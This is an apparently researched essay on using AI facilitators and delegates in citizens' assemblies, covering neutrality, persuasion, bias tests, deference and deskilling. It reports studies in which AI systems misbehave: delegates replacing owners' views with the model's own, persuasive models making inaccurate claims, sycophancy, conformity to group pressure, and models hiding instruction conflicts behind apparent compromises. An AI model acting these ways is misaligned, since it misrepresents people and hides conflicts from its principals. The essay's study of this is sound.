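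The formal definition partly guards against this because it is based on the worst result across a range of procedures, including ones in which Denise would be heard. The experiment, however, used only one procedure, and another model estimated how much people would approve of the results. Jarrett and colleagues accept that the best evidence of a delegate's faithfulness is the person's own endorsement. They intended their delegates for simulations and warn against substituting them for human accountability.

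### Delegates on a public website

On the Habermolt platform, people can check the AI agents that deliberate for them. Each agent interviews its owner and saves what it learns in a text file, which serves as its memory. At intervals the owner chooses, the agent looks through the open discussions and joins those it judges it knows enough about. It writes an opinion and ranks the proposed group statements, and the platform uses the Schulze method to combine the agents' rankings. The owner may not know at the time that the agent is taking part.

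Once a week, another LLM scores the agent's unreviewed actions for the risk that they misrepresent the owner. The platform emails the owner about the riskiest action, with a link to edit or withdraw it. Owners can also change the agent's memory, opinions and rankings at any time.

The agents' opinions tended to sound alike. *Habermolt* measured this by comparing embeddings of the opinions, where a similarity of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. Opinions that agents wrote from memory had an average similarity of 0.745 to others in the same discussion, compared with 0.649 when the agent first interviewed its owner about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with "Technical safety governance is". Agents with longer memories did not produce more distinctive opinions.

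This suggests that the model's own habits were replacing the owners' views, but it doesn't prove it. People may really have agreed, and those who completed an interview may already have had more unusual views. Only 33 opinions were based on topic interviews, compared with 766 from memory. A better test would ask people to pick their own delegate's opinion out of several.

Of 91 people whose agents had submitted opinions through the platform, only eight had ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied, or may never have looked. When owners correct their agent's memory, the change affects only future opinions, so the mistake may remain in every discussion the agent has already joined.

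A right to correct the record afterwards is therefore too weak for an assembly. A delegate should interview its owner about the specific question, show them what it plans to submit, and wait for their approval. If they don't reply, it should submit nothing. This makes delegation much less convenient, but without it the assembly can't tell whether a submission is the person's own view or a model's guess at it.

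### Why some delegates have more influence

Even AI delegates that represent people accurately may not have equal influence. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) ran 5,947 discussions in which AI delegates for simulated people divided a budget among four priorities. The final budget was closer to a person's wishes if they had told their delegate to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. Delegates also had more influence if they spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 rather than one of four other models.

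The researchers then had 746 real people try three ways of dividing a budget. Participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they joined the discussion themselves, 6.9 when a delegate spoke for them, and 6.1 when a single AI interviewed them and wrote the budget alone. They rated the first two about equally fair. But the other speakers were always AI agents, so the study doesn't show how using a delegate compares with a discussion among people.

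Some participants felt that their delegate gave in too easily, and one called theirs "steamrolled". People with less cooperative delegates liked delegation more. This could lead everyone to tell their delegate to push harder, making compromise more difficult. A forum that uses delegates should give them all the same model, instructions and word limit, and vary the speaking order. Nobody could then gain influence by paying for a better model, though people who explain themselves better in an interview would still have an advantage.

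### Whether an AI can count as a member

Simulated stakeholders should never vote or fill seats, because whoever writes them could then decide the result. Suppose 118 of an assembly's 150 members support a recommendation, just short of the 80% it needs. If organisers add ten simulated members who all vote in favour, support becomes 128 out of 160, or exactly 80%, and the recommendation passes without anyone changing their mind. Such a block vote is realistic, because the Korean characters were often nearly unanimous.

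A simulated stakeholder should not count towards the assembly's quotas. If too few people without a degree volunteer, adding an AI character without one would appear to fill the quota but leave real people without degrees just as underrepresented. Organisers would also lose the warning that their invitations had failed to reach people.

The case for letting a delegate vote is stronger, because it acts for a real person who may have agreed to this. Suppose the lottery had picked Denise and she fell ill before the final weekend. Her delegate could pass on a message she had approved. But if it voted based on an interview she gave on the first day, it would miss anything she had learned since, and her views might have changed. When participants in the study by Anthis and colleagues joined the discussion themselves, their preferred budgets shifted by an average of 15.4 percentage points. Denise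 should read the final text and vote from home, or not vote at all.

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, similarly want AI to make it easier for people to take part "without substituting machine judgment for human choice". Delegates could still help people outside the assembly. A thousand residents could each have a delegate interview them about the bus lane, then approve what it wrote. Members could read the results as evidence, as they would a public consultation, but only the members would vote.

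## What neutrality can mean for an AI in the room

People who ask for a neutral AI may want it to treat participants equally, take no side on the question, or have no effect on the outcome, and these demands can conflict.

Suppose seven residents are discussing what a yearly parking permit should cost. Six suggest about £50, and one suggests £200. An AI facilitator lists all seven figures in the order people gave them. It has treated everyone equally and expressed no opinion about the price. But the others might have ignored the £200 if it weren't on the screen beside their own figures. If the group settles on the average, the permit will cost about £71. Something similar may have happened in the charity experiment, where AI facilitators restated people's proposals and the allocation of some of the money changed.

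The AI could instead say "Most of you suggested about £50". This would stop the outlier from pulling up the price, but it would give one resident's proposal less attention than the others and nudge the group towards the majority. If the AI says nothing, the loudest resident may set the price.

Equal treatment can also mean treating people equally or treating positions equally. In the bus-lane group, eight residents support the lane and the shopkeeper opposes it. If everyone gets a minute, the supporters have eight minutes and the shopkeeper has one. If each position gets the same time, the shopkeeper can speak for eight times as long as each supporter, on average. An assembly needs to treat people equally when members take turns speaking, and positions equally when it sets out the arguments.

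Leaving the outcome unaffected is the hardest demand to defend, because organisers hire facilitators partly to change what happens. The outcome changes for a good reason if a facilitator draws out Denise's point and the group then moves the taxi bay, but for a bad reason if the group pays more for permits because a number appeared on a screen. Both changes count as steering, so organisers need to know how a shift came about as well as how large it was.

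### Why full neutrality is impossible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no AI can avoid favouring some political viewpoints over others. Neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance, which not everyone shares. A moderate position between left and right is still a political position, and doing nothing favours whichever side is already stronger. They add that nobody could confirm that an AI was neutral, because the consequences of an action are uncertain and nobody can fully know the intent behind it.

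They add that the text a model learns from has political leanings, as do the people who rate its answers during training. A model's choice of words is also partly random, so a model that is balanced on average can still lean to one side in a particular reply. Random leanings may cancel out over millions of chatbot conversations, but an assembly might receive only one summary of its second weekend.

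Some of the other arguments are weaker for an assembly. An AI facilitator doesn't need to find a midpoint between supporters and opponents of a bus lane, because it doesn't have to state a position. Assemblies already ask members to be tolerant and civil, so an AI that upholds these rules adds no new bias. Researchers can also measure an AI's average effect across many groups, though they can't know what a particular assembly would have decided without it, because each assembly runs only once.

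The argument therefore rules out neutrality in the sense of having no effect on the outcome, but not in the sense of equal treatment or silence on the question. Fisher and colleagues still want developers to pursue neutrality. They quote the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and describe eight ways to approximate it, each of which would work differently in an assembly.

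| Approximation | What it involves | How it would work in an assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The AI declines to answer | Keeps the AI's opinions out, but may withhold facts that members need |
| Avoidance | The AI gives related information without answering | Even a fact such as current spending can look like a recommendation |
| Reasonable pluralism | The AI presents all reasonable views | Someone must decide which views are reasonable, and a long list is hard to absorb |
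| Output transparency | The AI labels a biased reply as biased | Members still read the biased reply |
| Uniform neutrality | The AI responds in the same way whoever is asking | Supports equal treatment, but may ignore a member's need for simpler wording |
| Reflective neutrality | The AI mirrors each user's own leanings | Members would get different accounts of the same issue |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's known biases | Helps organisers choose a model, but doesn't remove the biases |
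| Neutrality through diversity | People can choose among models with different leanings | Using several models would stop every table from leaning the same way, but each table would still have one model's bias |

An assembly can combine several kinds of neutrality. The AI should apply the same rules to every member and present the range of views when it describes the issue. If someone asks what it would choose, it should decline to say and offer to list the arguments members have raised so far.

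### Whether neutrality protects the status quo

The argument about doing nothing leads to a common objection that a neutral facilitator helps keep things as they are. If a recommendation needs 80% support and the AI stays out of the argument, the high street will remain unchanged unless the lane's supporters reach that threshold, while opponents don't have to persuade anyone. Fisher and colleagues cite writers who argue that neutrality in the form of inaction has made racism in the United States worse.

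Silence has consequences, but they don't always favour the status quo. If the council has spent months promoting the lane, the lane's supporters may be the stronger side, and a silent facilitator would leave the shopkeeper to argue against them alone.

Facilitators can reply that they can be impartial without being passive, by supporting each side in turn. An AI might ask the group, "What is the strongest reason to leave the street as it is?" After the group had discussed this, the AI would ask for the strongest reason to build the lane, and then invite each side to answer the other. The shopkeeper's position would get as much help as the eight supporters' position.

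This answers the charge of passivity well, but someone still has to decide what counts as a side. If the AI looks only for supporters and opponents, it could leave out Denise, so it should also ask whether anyone holds a different position. Supporting each side also doesn't help a resident who thinks the council should be discussing bus fares instead. The facilitators' code would allow the group to take up that question if it wanted to.

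When the AI supports a side, it should draw the arguments from members and the information kit. If it writes them itself, it may do more than help members express their views, because AI-written arguments can change people's minds.

### How much AI can shift political opinions

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) report the largest experiments on this in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. They recruited 76,977 UK adults and tested 19 LLMs on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation averaging nine minutes. The researchers instructed every model to argue for a particular position, and compared the results with those of people who had no such conversation.

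A conversation with GPT-4o shifted opinions by about 9 points, compared with 6.1 points for a 200-word message the same model wrote. A month later, 36 to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

Supplying facts and evidence was the most effective of eight strategies. It shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the conversation to the person added less than half a point. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions shifted opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who had initially disagreed.

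The more persuasive settings also tended to produce less accurate claims. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. Another model, when told to make information up, made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive.

*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes related experiments that Lin and colleagues published in *Nature*. More than 2,300 people in the United States exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Support for the model's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of this effect lasted a month. The effect was larger among people who initially opposed the candidate. *AI Chatbots Are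 Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her after about six minutes.

Lin and colleagues found much larger shifts, of ten points or more, when the topic was a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. People may have had less settled views on this than on Trump. Members of citizens' assemblies often begin without firm opinions on the issue, so they may also be easier to sway.

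AI may now be more persuasive than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with elite debaters, including four world champions.

#### When nobody tells the AI to persuade

The researchers had told the models to persuade, so these results aren't estimates of how far an AI facilitator would shift opinions, but they do suggest how one could persuade by accident. Suppose members ask an AI about the bus lane, and its answers contain six facts in favour and two against. Even if every fact is true and the AI never recommends anything, it is still using the strategy that worked best in the experiments.

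An AI that isn't trying to persuade people can leave their opinions unchanged. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in an online conversation about a divisive topic an AI assistant that suggested messages. The other person rated the conversation as better, and both became more willing to let political opponents express their views. Neither person's policy positions changed. However, the person with the assistant could edit or ignore its suggestions before the other person saw them, whereas an AI facilitator usually posts directly to the group.

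An AI might have more or less influence in an assembly than in these experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues think its influence in ordinary life may be limited because few people will choose to have long political discussions with a chatbot, but assembly members have already agreed to spend days on the issue. The participants in Lin's experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out, whereas members may be less wary of a facilitator that organisers call neutral. But members also hear from experts and one another, so the AI's arguments have more competition.

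### How developers test for even-handedness

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tests whether a model gives opposing political requests the same quality of help. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a method called paired prompts. One prompt might ask for an essay defending a Democratic health policy, and its partner would ask for an essay defending the Republican alternative. Another model then grades the two answers on three measures:

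- **Even-handedness:** whether both answers are similarly helpful, detailed and well supported.
- **Opposing perspectives:** whether the answers acknowledge counterarguments.
- **Refusals:** whether the model declines either request.

The 2025 test used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reported scores of 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6.

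These scores depend partly on the grader. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on 92% of even-handedness judgements. But Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes approved a pair of answers in which one sounded neutral but didn't do the requested task.

OpenAI uses a different test. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, ranging from an angry liberal question through a neutral one to an angry conservative one. A grading model looks for five kinds of bias:

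- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than another
- refusing to engage without a good reason.

Bias scores run from 0 to 1, with lower meaning less bias. The worst scores for two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, were 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies in real use showed any political bias, although most of those conversations weren't about politics. The models did worst on emotionally charged questions, especially strongly worded liberal ones. This could matter at an assembly table, where an AI might pick up one angry member's slant in front of everyone.

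#### The rules behind the tests

Anthropic wants Claude to avoid volunteering political opinions, to use neutral terms, and to present several perspectives where people disagree about facts or morals. Claude should also be able to describe each side's views in a way that side would recognise, which a facilitator would need to do to support each side in turn. Anthropic bases this approach on a principle in Claude's constitution, which sets out how it wants the model to behave.

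OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The latest version, introduced on October 29 in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), organises its guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes supporting human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This fits an assembly well, but it is far too general to settle whether a facilitator should repeat the £200 proposal. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and don't help with hard cases.

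A developer's rules and scores may not apply to an assembly's own tool. Anthropic doesn't require businesses that build on its models to follow its standards for even-handedness. In the 2025 test, the Claude models were given the instructions that Anthropic uses on its own website. An assembly tool built on the same model might have different instructions, which could make it more or less even-handed.

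#### Why these tests miss effects on groups

A model could pass both tests and still favour one side of a discussion, because both tests grade individual replies. Suppose an AI answers every resident politely and in equal detail, but usually invites a supporter of the bus lane to speak first and repeats supporters' proposals more often. No single reply would look biased. Anthropic acknowledges that its test covers only one response to one short prompt.

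Paired prompts also rely on two requests that mirror each other, but real groups are rarely so symmetrical. An AI that answers every comment in the same depth will spend far more words on the eight supporters than on the shopkeeper. The test can't show whether this is fair, because it doesn't distinguish treating people equally from treating positions equally.

A closer equivalent would be to replay the bus-lane discussion with the positions swapped, so that eight people oppose the lane and one supports it. Researchers could then check whether the AI calls on people and restates their proposals the same way as before. This would reveal unequal treatment, but to find out whether the AI changes decisions, they would need to compare real groups with and without it.

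### When a participant says something false

Suppose a resident says of a proposed bus lane, "Ambulances can't use it, so people will die." According to the assembly's information kit, ambulances can use bus lanes. Nobody at the table objects, and two supporters of the lane begin to waver.

The AI could stay silent, as Stanford's platform does. This gives other members a chance to correct the mistake, and nobody can accuse the AI of taking sides. But if no one else knows the answer, the group may reject the lane because of something untrue, and the AI's silence will have helped the lane's opponents.

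The AI could correct the resident itself. This is quick, and it doesn't violate neutrality merely because the correction helps one side. Fisher and colleagues warn against "both-sidesism", in which an AI treats a less credible view as equally valid. If one side makes more mistakes, an accurate AI will correct that side more often.

However, the AI may itself be wrong. *A conversational AI toolkit for citizen deliberation in party primary elections* (2026) warns that language models can state false information confidently. Their mistakes may also be uneven. In Lin's experiments, models made more inaccurate claims when they argued for right-leaning candidates, even when instructed to be truthful. An AI with uneven knowledge could reliably correct one side's errors but miss the other side's, or introduce errors of its own.

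Members may also reject an accurate correction if they distrust the AI. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), ChatGPT tried to correct people's economic misconceptions over three rounds of messages, and it was less persuasive when they perceived it as politically biased. A member whom the AI corrects in public may stop listening to it or stop speaking.

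A third option is to refer the group to the assembly's evidence. The AI could say, "The information kit has a page on emergency vehicles. Shall we look at it?" Members can then read the answer for themselves, and the resident has a chance to withdraw the claim. If the kit doesn't cover the point, the AI can add it to the questions for the experts and remind the group that it is unresolved.

Referral takes longer, and the kit or the experts may be wrong, so members should be able to challenge them like any other evidence. The AI could also show bias in which claims it refers, so it should refer any checkable claim that seems to be influencing the group, whichever side it helps and whether or not the AI believes it. If it referred only claims it thought were false, members would soon hear "Shall we look at it?" as an accusation.

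Referral is the best default for disputed facts about the issue, although this conclusion rests on reasoning rather than a trial comparing the three responses. The AI can directly correct mistakes about procedure, such as the time of a vote, if the organisers have given it the answer. It should also correct its own errors as soon as it learns of them.

Some statements sound factual but aren't yet true or false. "The lane will ruin the high street" is a prediction, so the AI could ask what has happened on similar streets. "Buses matter more than parking" is a judgement about priorities, so the AI has nothing to correct.

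An AI that summarises the discussion should include the evidence against any false claim it repeats. It could write, "One resident said ambulances can't use bus lanes. According to the information kit, they can." If the group hasn't had time to check a claim, the AI should note that in the summary, and members should get the answer before they vote.

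## When the AI should defer, and to whom

When an AI refers a disputed fact back to the group, it is deferring to the members. Deferring is harder when speakers, facilitators, members and organisers give the AI conflicting instructions, so it needs to know who decides what.

### Who decides what

| Who | What they decide | What they can't decide |
|---|---|---|
| A speaker | What they meant | What anyone else said or meant |
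| The human facilitator | How the session runs, including when the AI should be quiet | What the members concluded |
| The members | The recommendation and its wording | What a dissenting member said |
| The organiser | The assembly's question and rules, announced before it starts | Which objections reach the report |

Whom the AI should defer to in an assembly depends on the subject, not on rank. It should accept a member's account of what she meant even if the organiser disagrees, but it shouldn't change the voting threshold at her request. Some requests don't fall clearly under one person's authority. If members of an assembly about a bus lane want to discuss bus fares instead, the AI shouldn't steer them back or rewrite the question. It should tell the human facilitator, who can raise it with the organiser.

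*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers typically train LLMs as if all instructions came from a single user. The researchers gave 26 models requests from several people at an invented company, where senior staff could overrule junior staff. Nearly all the models carried out instructions less accurately when the requests conflicted. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 94% to 87%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 86% to 62%. The researchers suggest that a model without a clear rule may favour whoever sounds most assertive, though they didn't test this.

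The experiment tested obedience to rank, which would be the wrong rule for an assembly. Yang and colleagues say that in real use, authority should come from an explicit policy that people can check and contest. Organisers could put a table like the one above in the AI's instructions and give members a printed copy.

### When the majority wants an objection left out

Suppose the ten residents vote eight to two for the bus lane, without moving the taxi bay. The AI drafts their report, which includes the recommendation and a sentence about Denise's objection. Several supporters tell the AI to delete that sentence. They have listened to Denise and voted, and they fear the council will use her objection as an excuse to do nothing.

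The AI should accept the group's conclusion, even if it seems unfair to Denise. It can leave her condition out of the recommendation and include the majority's reasons for rejecting it. But the vote doesn't change the fact that she objected, and if the report doesn't mention this, the council may assume that nobody saw an access problem.

Every report leaves things out, so the AI has to distinguish shortening the record from falsifying it. A cut falsifies the record if it would lead readers to believe something untrue about what members said or how far they agreed. For example, the AI could cut a joke about bus drivers without falsifying the record, but not the only objection about disabled access. The AI can also check whether it would make the same cut if the objection came from the majority.

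The AI isn't blocking the eight citizens' recommendation, though some might object to a machine overruling them about their own report. Denise is a citizen too, and the majority's decision carries weight with the council partly because the process gave everyone a hearing. The report is the council's evidence that it did.

The AI's refusal should be narrow and open. It could say, "I can leave this out of the recommendation, but the record has to show that a member objected. Would you like to add your reply?" If the majority still disagrees, they can write their own report. The AI shouldn't secretly restore the sentence or contact the council, but it should leave Denise's objection in its own record of the discussion.

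#### When the organiser asks for the same thing

The organiser now tells the AI to remove the objection. The organiser may have a fair reason, such as a one-page limit for every table's report. The AI could then shorten the objection, or move every table's objections to an annex. But if the organiser singles out Denise's objection after hearing it, rather than applying a general rule about reports, the AI should refuse, as it refused the majority.

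An organiser's instruction is more dangerous than a majority's because the organiser usually controls the AI's settings, which members may never see. The AI should say openly that it has received the instruction. If the organiser cuts the sentence, the report should state that it was cut. An organiser could still edit the file by hand or switch to a model that would comply, so members also need access to the original record.

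If Denise herself makes the request because she fears that readers will identify her, the AI should remove the personal details and ask whether she wants to keep the point about the bay. It should ask privately, in case someone has pressured her to withdraw it. Organisers shouldn't rely on the AI alone to keep her details confidential. In tests by Yang and colleagues that included attempts to trick the models, Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 to 91.1 over ten rounds of conversation.

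#### Quiet compromises

An AI told both to record all objections and to omit Denise's might write, "The group also discussed access." That sentence hides her objection while appearing to be a compromise. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) gave five small and mid-sized models conflicting instructions of equal rank. The models could identify the conflict when asked, but often didn't mention it while doing the task. Even answers that looked like compromises could favour one side.

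*ConInstruct* (2025) considers it best for a model to point out conflicting instructions and ask the user to resolve the conflict. In an assembly, the AI should do this in front of everyone affected. If it asks only the person who gave the latest instruction, that person will probably choose their own.

### Agreeing in order to please

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate people too much. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that models approved of users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. Users trusted the sycophantic models more and rated their answers higher. Developers often train models on such ratings, which can make them more sycophantic.

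Sycophantic AI advice can still bring people with opposite leanings closer together. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found this effect in 10,019 conversations about 30 decisions, even though on average 62% of the points the AI raised supported what the user already favoured. This may be because the other 38% included points users hadn't considered.

In a group, pleasing some people can harm others. If an AI seeks approval from the bus-lane group, it may favor the supporters, who outnumber the opponents eight to two. It might call the supporters' arguments "strong" and Denise's a "concern", or ask Denise whether she can live with the lane but not ask the supporters whether they could move the bay. It might also follow one loud member who keeps giving it instructions. Average satisfaction scores could hide all this, because eight happy residents outweigh two unhappy ones.

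#### What group experiments have found

Most experiments on this put an LLM among simulated people. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) told six models that they were in a 20-person meeting to choose whether to display an apple or a banana. Each model had a stated private preference and was then told that other people wanted the other fruit.

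Four of the six models switched to the others' choice more often when the ballot was public than when it was secret. Since the others had no extra information, this suggests that the models were conforming to fit in rather than to find a better answer. Five of the six conformed more when told that the vote would affect how others evaluated them. The researchers could also get some models to conform to a particular speaker by telling them that the group had often endorsed that speaker before.

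*From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) compared groups of LLMs with groups of people and found that the LLMs moved more strongly towards their peers' answers. This helped when the majority had a better answer, but a single move towards a worse one could wipe out the benefit of working as a group.

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reviews research which found that a unanimous group reliably overrides a model's own answer, but that the effect weakens if even one peer disagrees with the others. This is another reason to keep Denise's objection in the record. If the AI loses the objection after the first session, it may treat the group as unanimous in the next.

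The models in these experiments voted or answered questions rather than facilitating, and Bito and colleagues used older models such as GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. The experiments show that LLMs can give in to a group, but not how often an AI facilitator would.

*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that tested a way to protect a lone dissenter. Its 96 participants worked in groups of three "seniors" and one "junior" who disagreed with them. In one version, the AI posted its own counterarguments. In another, the junior could also send the AI private messages, which it rephrased and posted as its own opinion so that nobody would know who disagreed.

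The AI's own counterarguments improved the atmosphere and made people more satisfied. With the private channel, juniors participated more but felt less safe and less satisfied. There were only 24 juniors, so the result is tentative, but it suggests that hiding a dissenter's identity doesn't necessarily protect them. Anonymity also stops the group from asking the dissenter what they meant. An AI can offer to pass on a member's point anonymously, but it should say that the point came from a member and let that member approve the wording.

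### What members should do for themselves

Even if an AI accepts all the members' decisions, it can do so much of the work that they have little left to think through. Chwalisz and colleagues, who value assemblies partly as places to practise civic abilities, call these abilities "deliberative muscles" because they weaken without exercise. They list seven:

- **Self-reflection:** examining your own values and beliefs.
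- **Reasoning:** weighing evidence and expert claims.
- **Dialogue:** listening, responding and giving reasons.
- **Vulnerability:** sharing feelings and tolerating conflict.
- **Collaboration:** turning individual opinions into a shared judgement.
- **Imagination:** picturing alternatives clearly enough to discuss them.
- **Facilitation:** guiding a group and helping others learn to do so.

The scientist David Krakauer distinguishes between tools that strengthen an ability and tools that replace it. Someone who trains with an abacus can still do arithmetic without it, but someone who always uses a calculator may not be able to. The distinction isn't absolute, since a calculator can also free people to do harder mathematics.

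An AI can do the same task in a way that replaces members' work or supports it. If it sorts a discussion into themes and tells members "this is what you said", it replaces their collaboration. One facilitator told Chwalisz and colleagues that grouping ideas is "the heart of the process". If the AI offers a rough first version for members to question and revise, they still do much of that work. In dialogue, an AI can help Denise explain herself by asking "What experience is behind that?", but turning her notes into a polished speech replaces her effort.

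Chwalisz and colleagues accept some automation. They think automating transcription and translation takes away almost none of members' practice, and that automating the first draft of a summary may be worth some lost practice. They leave open what to do when an AI could produce a better recommendation that members understand but couldn't have written themselves.

This is the hardest case for their argument, because only the 150 members get the practice, while a bad traffic plan affects the whole city. They answer that many assemblies, over many years, would spread these abilities through society. That is plausible, but a council can't assume that this future benefit outweighs the harm of a worse plan now.

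#### Whether brief AI use weakens skills

Chwalisz and colleagues claim that relying on AI weakens reasoning, citing *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, by Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026). In the study's three randomised experiments, some people used GPT-5 for about ten minutes and then lost access without warning. Everyone then did three more problems alone.

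| Task | Solved alone after using AI | Solved by people who never had AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% |

The second experiment is a better guide to the effect on fractions than the first. In the first, the researchers excluded people who solved too few practice problems, but weaker participants could pass this check by copying the AI's answers. The second screened people with a test they took without AI, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6.

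How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, participants who mostly asked it for answers solved 65% of the problems when they later worked alone, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had no AI. But participants chose how to use it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Chwalisz and colleagues accurately describe the result from Liu and colleagues, but it doesn't show that people lose the ability to reason. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so they don't know whether the effect lasts even a few hours. People who asked for answers also missed practice that the others got, so they may have failed to improve rather than lost a skill. The study didn't involve group discussion either. It gives organisers a reason to prefer AI that offers questions and hints over AI that gives finished answers, but it doesn't prove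 that an AI summary makes people worse citizens.

### Tools that help people reflect

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI that mostly asks questions. The AI asked people what they thought, what they knew or were only assuming, and how an opponent might reason. Before discussing a US policy in groups of three, 1,173 people spent seven minutes talking to the AI, writing answers to similar questions alone, or watching an unrelated video.

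Groups had better discussions after the AI conversations than after the video or writing alone. About 62% of the AI groups scored above the typical video group, where 50% would mean no difference. The benefit appeared in groups whose members disagreed. Writing alone brought no clear improvement and left people with more extreme views than the video did.

The scores may favour the AI, because the same model that questioned people also graded their discussions. The researchers judged the grading reliable after comparing it with another model's grades and having people review 108 messages.

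Unlike the people in Liu's experiments, these participants did better at the next task after the AI was gone. This is encouraging by Krakauer's standard, but that task was a discussion of the same topic, held almost immediately afterward. Li and colleagues didn't test whether people would also discuss a new issue better a month later.

The AI didn't seem to steer opinions overall. During the reflection stage, 30% of people who used it changed their rating of the policy, compared with 17% of those who watched the video. But by the end of the discussion, opinions had moved by similar amounts and in the same direction in all three conditions.

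#### "Ventriloquism with good UX"

A reflection tool can still attribute views to people that they don't hold. Assembly members in Japan use Cartographer, a tool that Shutaro Aoyama helped develop, to work out their views after hearing an expert. Each table then reviews its members' results on a screen. Chwalisz and colleagues quote Aoyama's warning that such a tool can become "ventriloquism with good UX" (user experience), by giving people a coherent view that they mistake for their own.

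Suppose Denise types, "I'm worried about my taxi," and the AI replies, "You believe that streets should put accessibility before speed." She may accept this because it sounds better than what she wrote. But she said nothing about speed, and she would accept the lane if the bay moved. Giving her the final say doesn't fully protect her if the AI has already shaped what she thinks she meant.

The experiment by Li and colleagues covered only the questions, so it doesn't settle this worry. In the original proposal, the AI also writes a synthesis, and ventriloquism seems most likely there. A safer tool would have Denise write her view first, then ask her about gaps without changing her words. Its questions could still influence her, so organisers should test whether the wording or order of the questions affects the views people reach.

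### When the alternative is no facilitator

Most groups can't pay for a facilitator, and trained ones are scarce, so the choice is often between an AI and no facilitator. Concerns about replacing human facilitators can seem irrelevant to a residents' group that has never had one. In the hiring experiment by Córdova and colleagues, groups did better with an AI facilitator than with none.

This is a good argument for AI in groups that would otherwise have no help, although other experiments found smaller benefits or none. It is weaker for a funded assembly that could hire people. If organisers get used to a cheap AI, they may train fewer facilitators, which would make the shortage permanent.

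A third option is for members to learn to facilitate. An AI could privately remind the member running the table that someone hasn't spoken, and let that member decide what to do. Chwalisz and colleagues point out that a human facilitator who does everything also leaves a group no better at running itself. They think the best facilitators, human or AI, gradually withdraw.

### When to step back

Once members have done a task themselves for a whole session without prompting, an AI facilitator could stop doing it unless they ask for help.

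Suppose that on the first day, the AI asks the members at a table to respond to a point that everyone has ignored. On the second day, it privately prompts the member running the discussion to ask instead. If members notice ignored points by themselves on the third day, it stops prompting them. It could still help with another task they haven't learned yet, such as keeping time.

The rule shouldn't apply to everything. Someone who needs captions or translation will still need them on the last day, and the AI should keep an accurate record for as long as the organisers rely on it to do so. Nobody has tested this rule in an assembly, and one session may be too short to show that a group has learned a skill.

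Before stepping back, the AI should privately ask every member whether they still need its help, and continue if even one or two say they do. The majority shouldn't make this decision alone, since confident members may think a discussion is going well because they do most of the talking.

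## What participants and the public must be told

Members can correct an AI's summary, or ask the AI to stop helping, only if they know it is there. Telling them this is the minimum, and they need to know much more to judge the tool.

| What to disclose | Example from a traffic assembly | What people can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| That an AI is present | The voice at the table belongs to an AI | Decide how far to trust it, or decline to use it |
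| Its role | It invites people to speak and summarises the discussion | Notice if it does something else, such as arguing for the bus lane |
| The model and its instructions | The model's name and version, and the full text of its instructions | Look up its known biases and spot an instruction that favours one side |
| Who pays for it and controls it | The council pays, and the operator writes the instructions | Ask whether anyone with a stake in the answer can change what it does |
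| What it records | Audio and a transcript with names, which the operator later deletes | Decide what to say in front of it |
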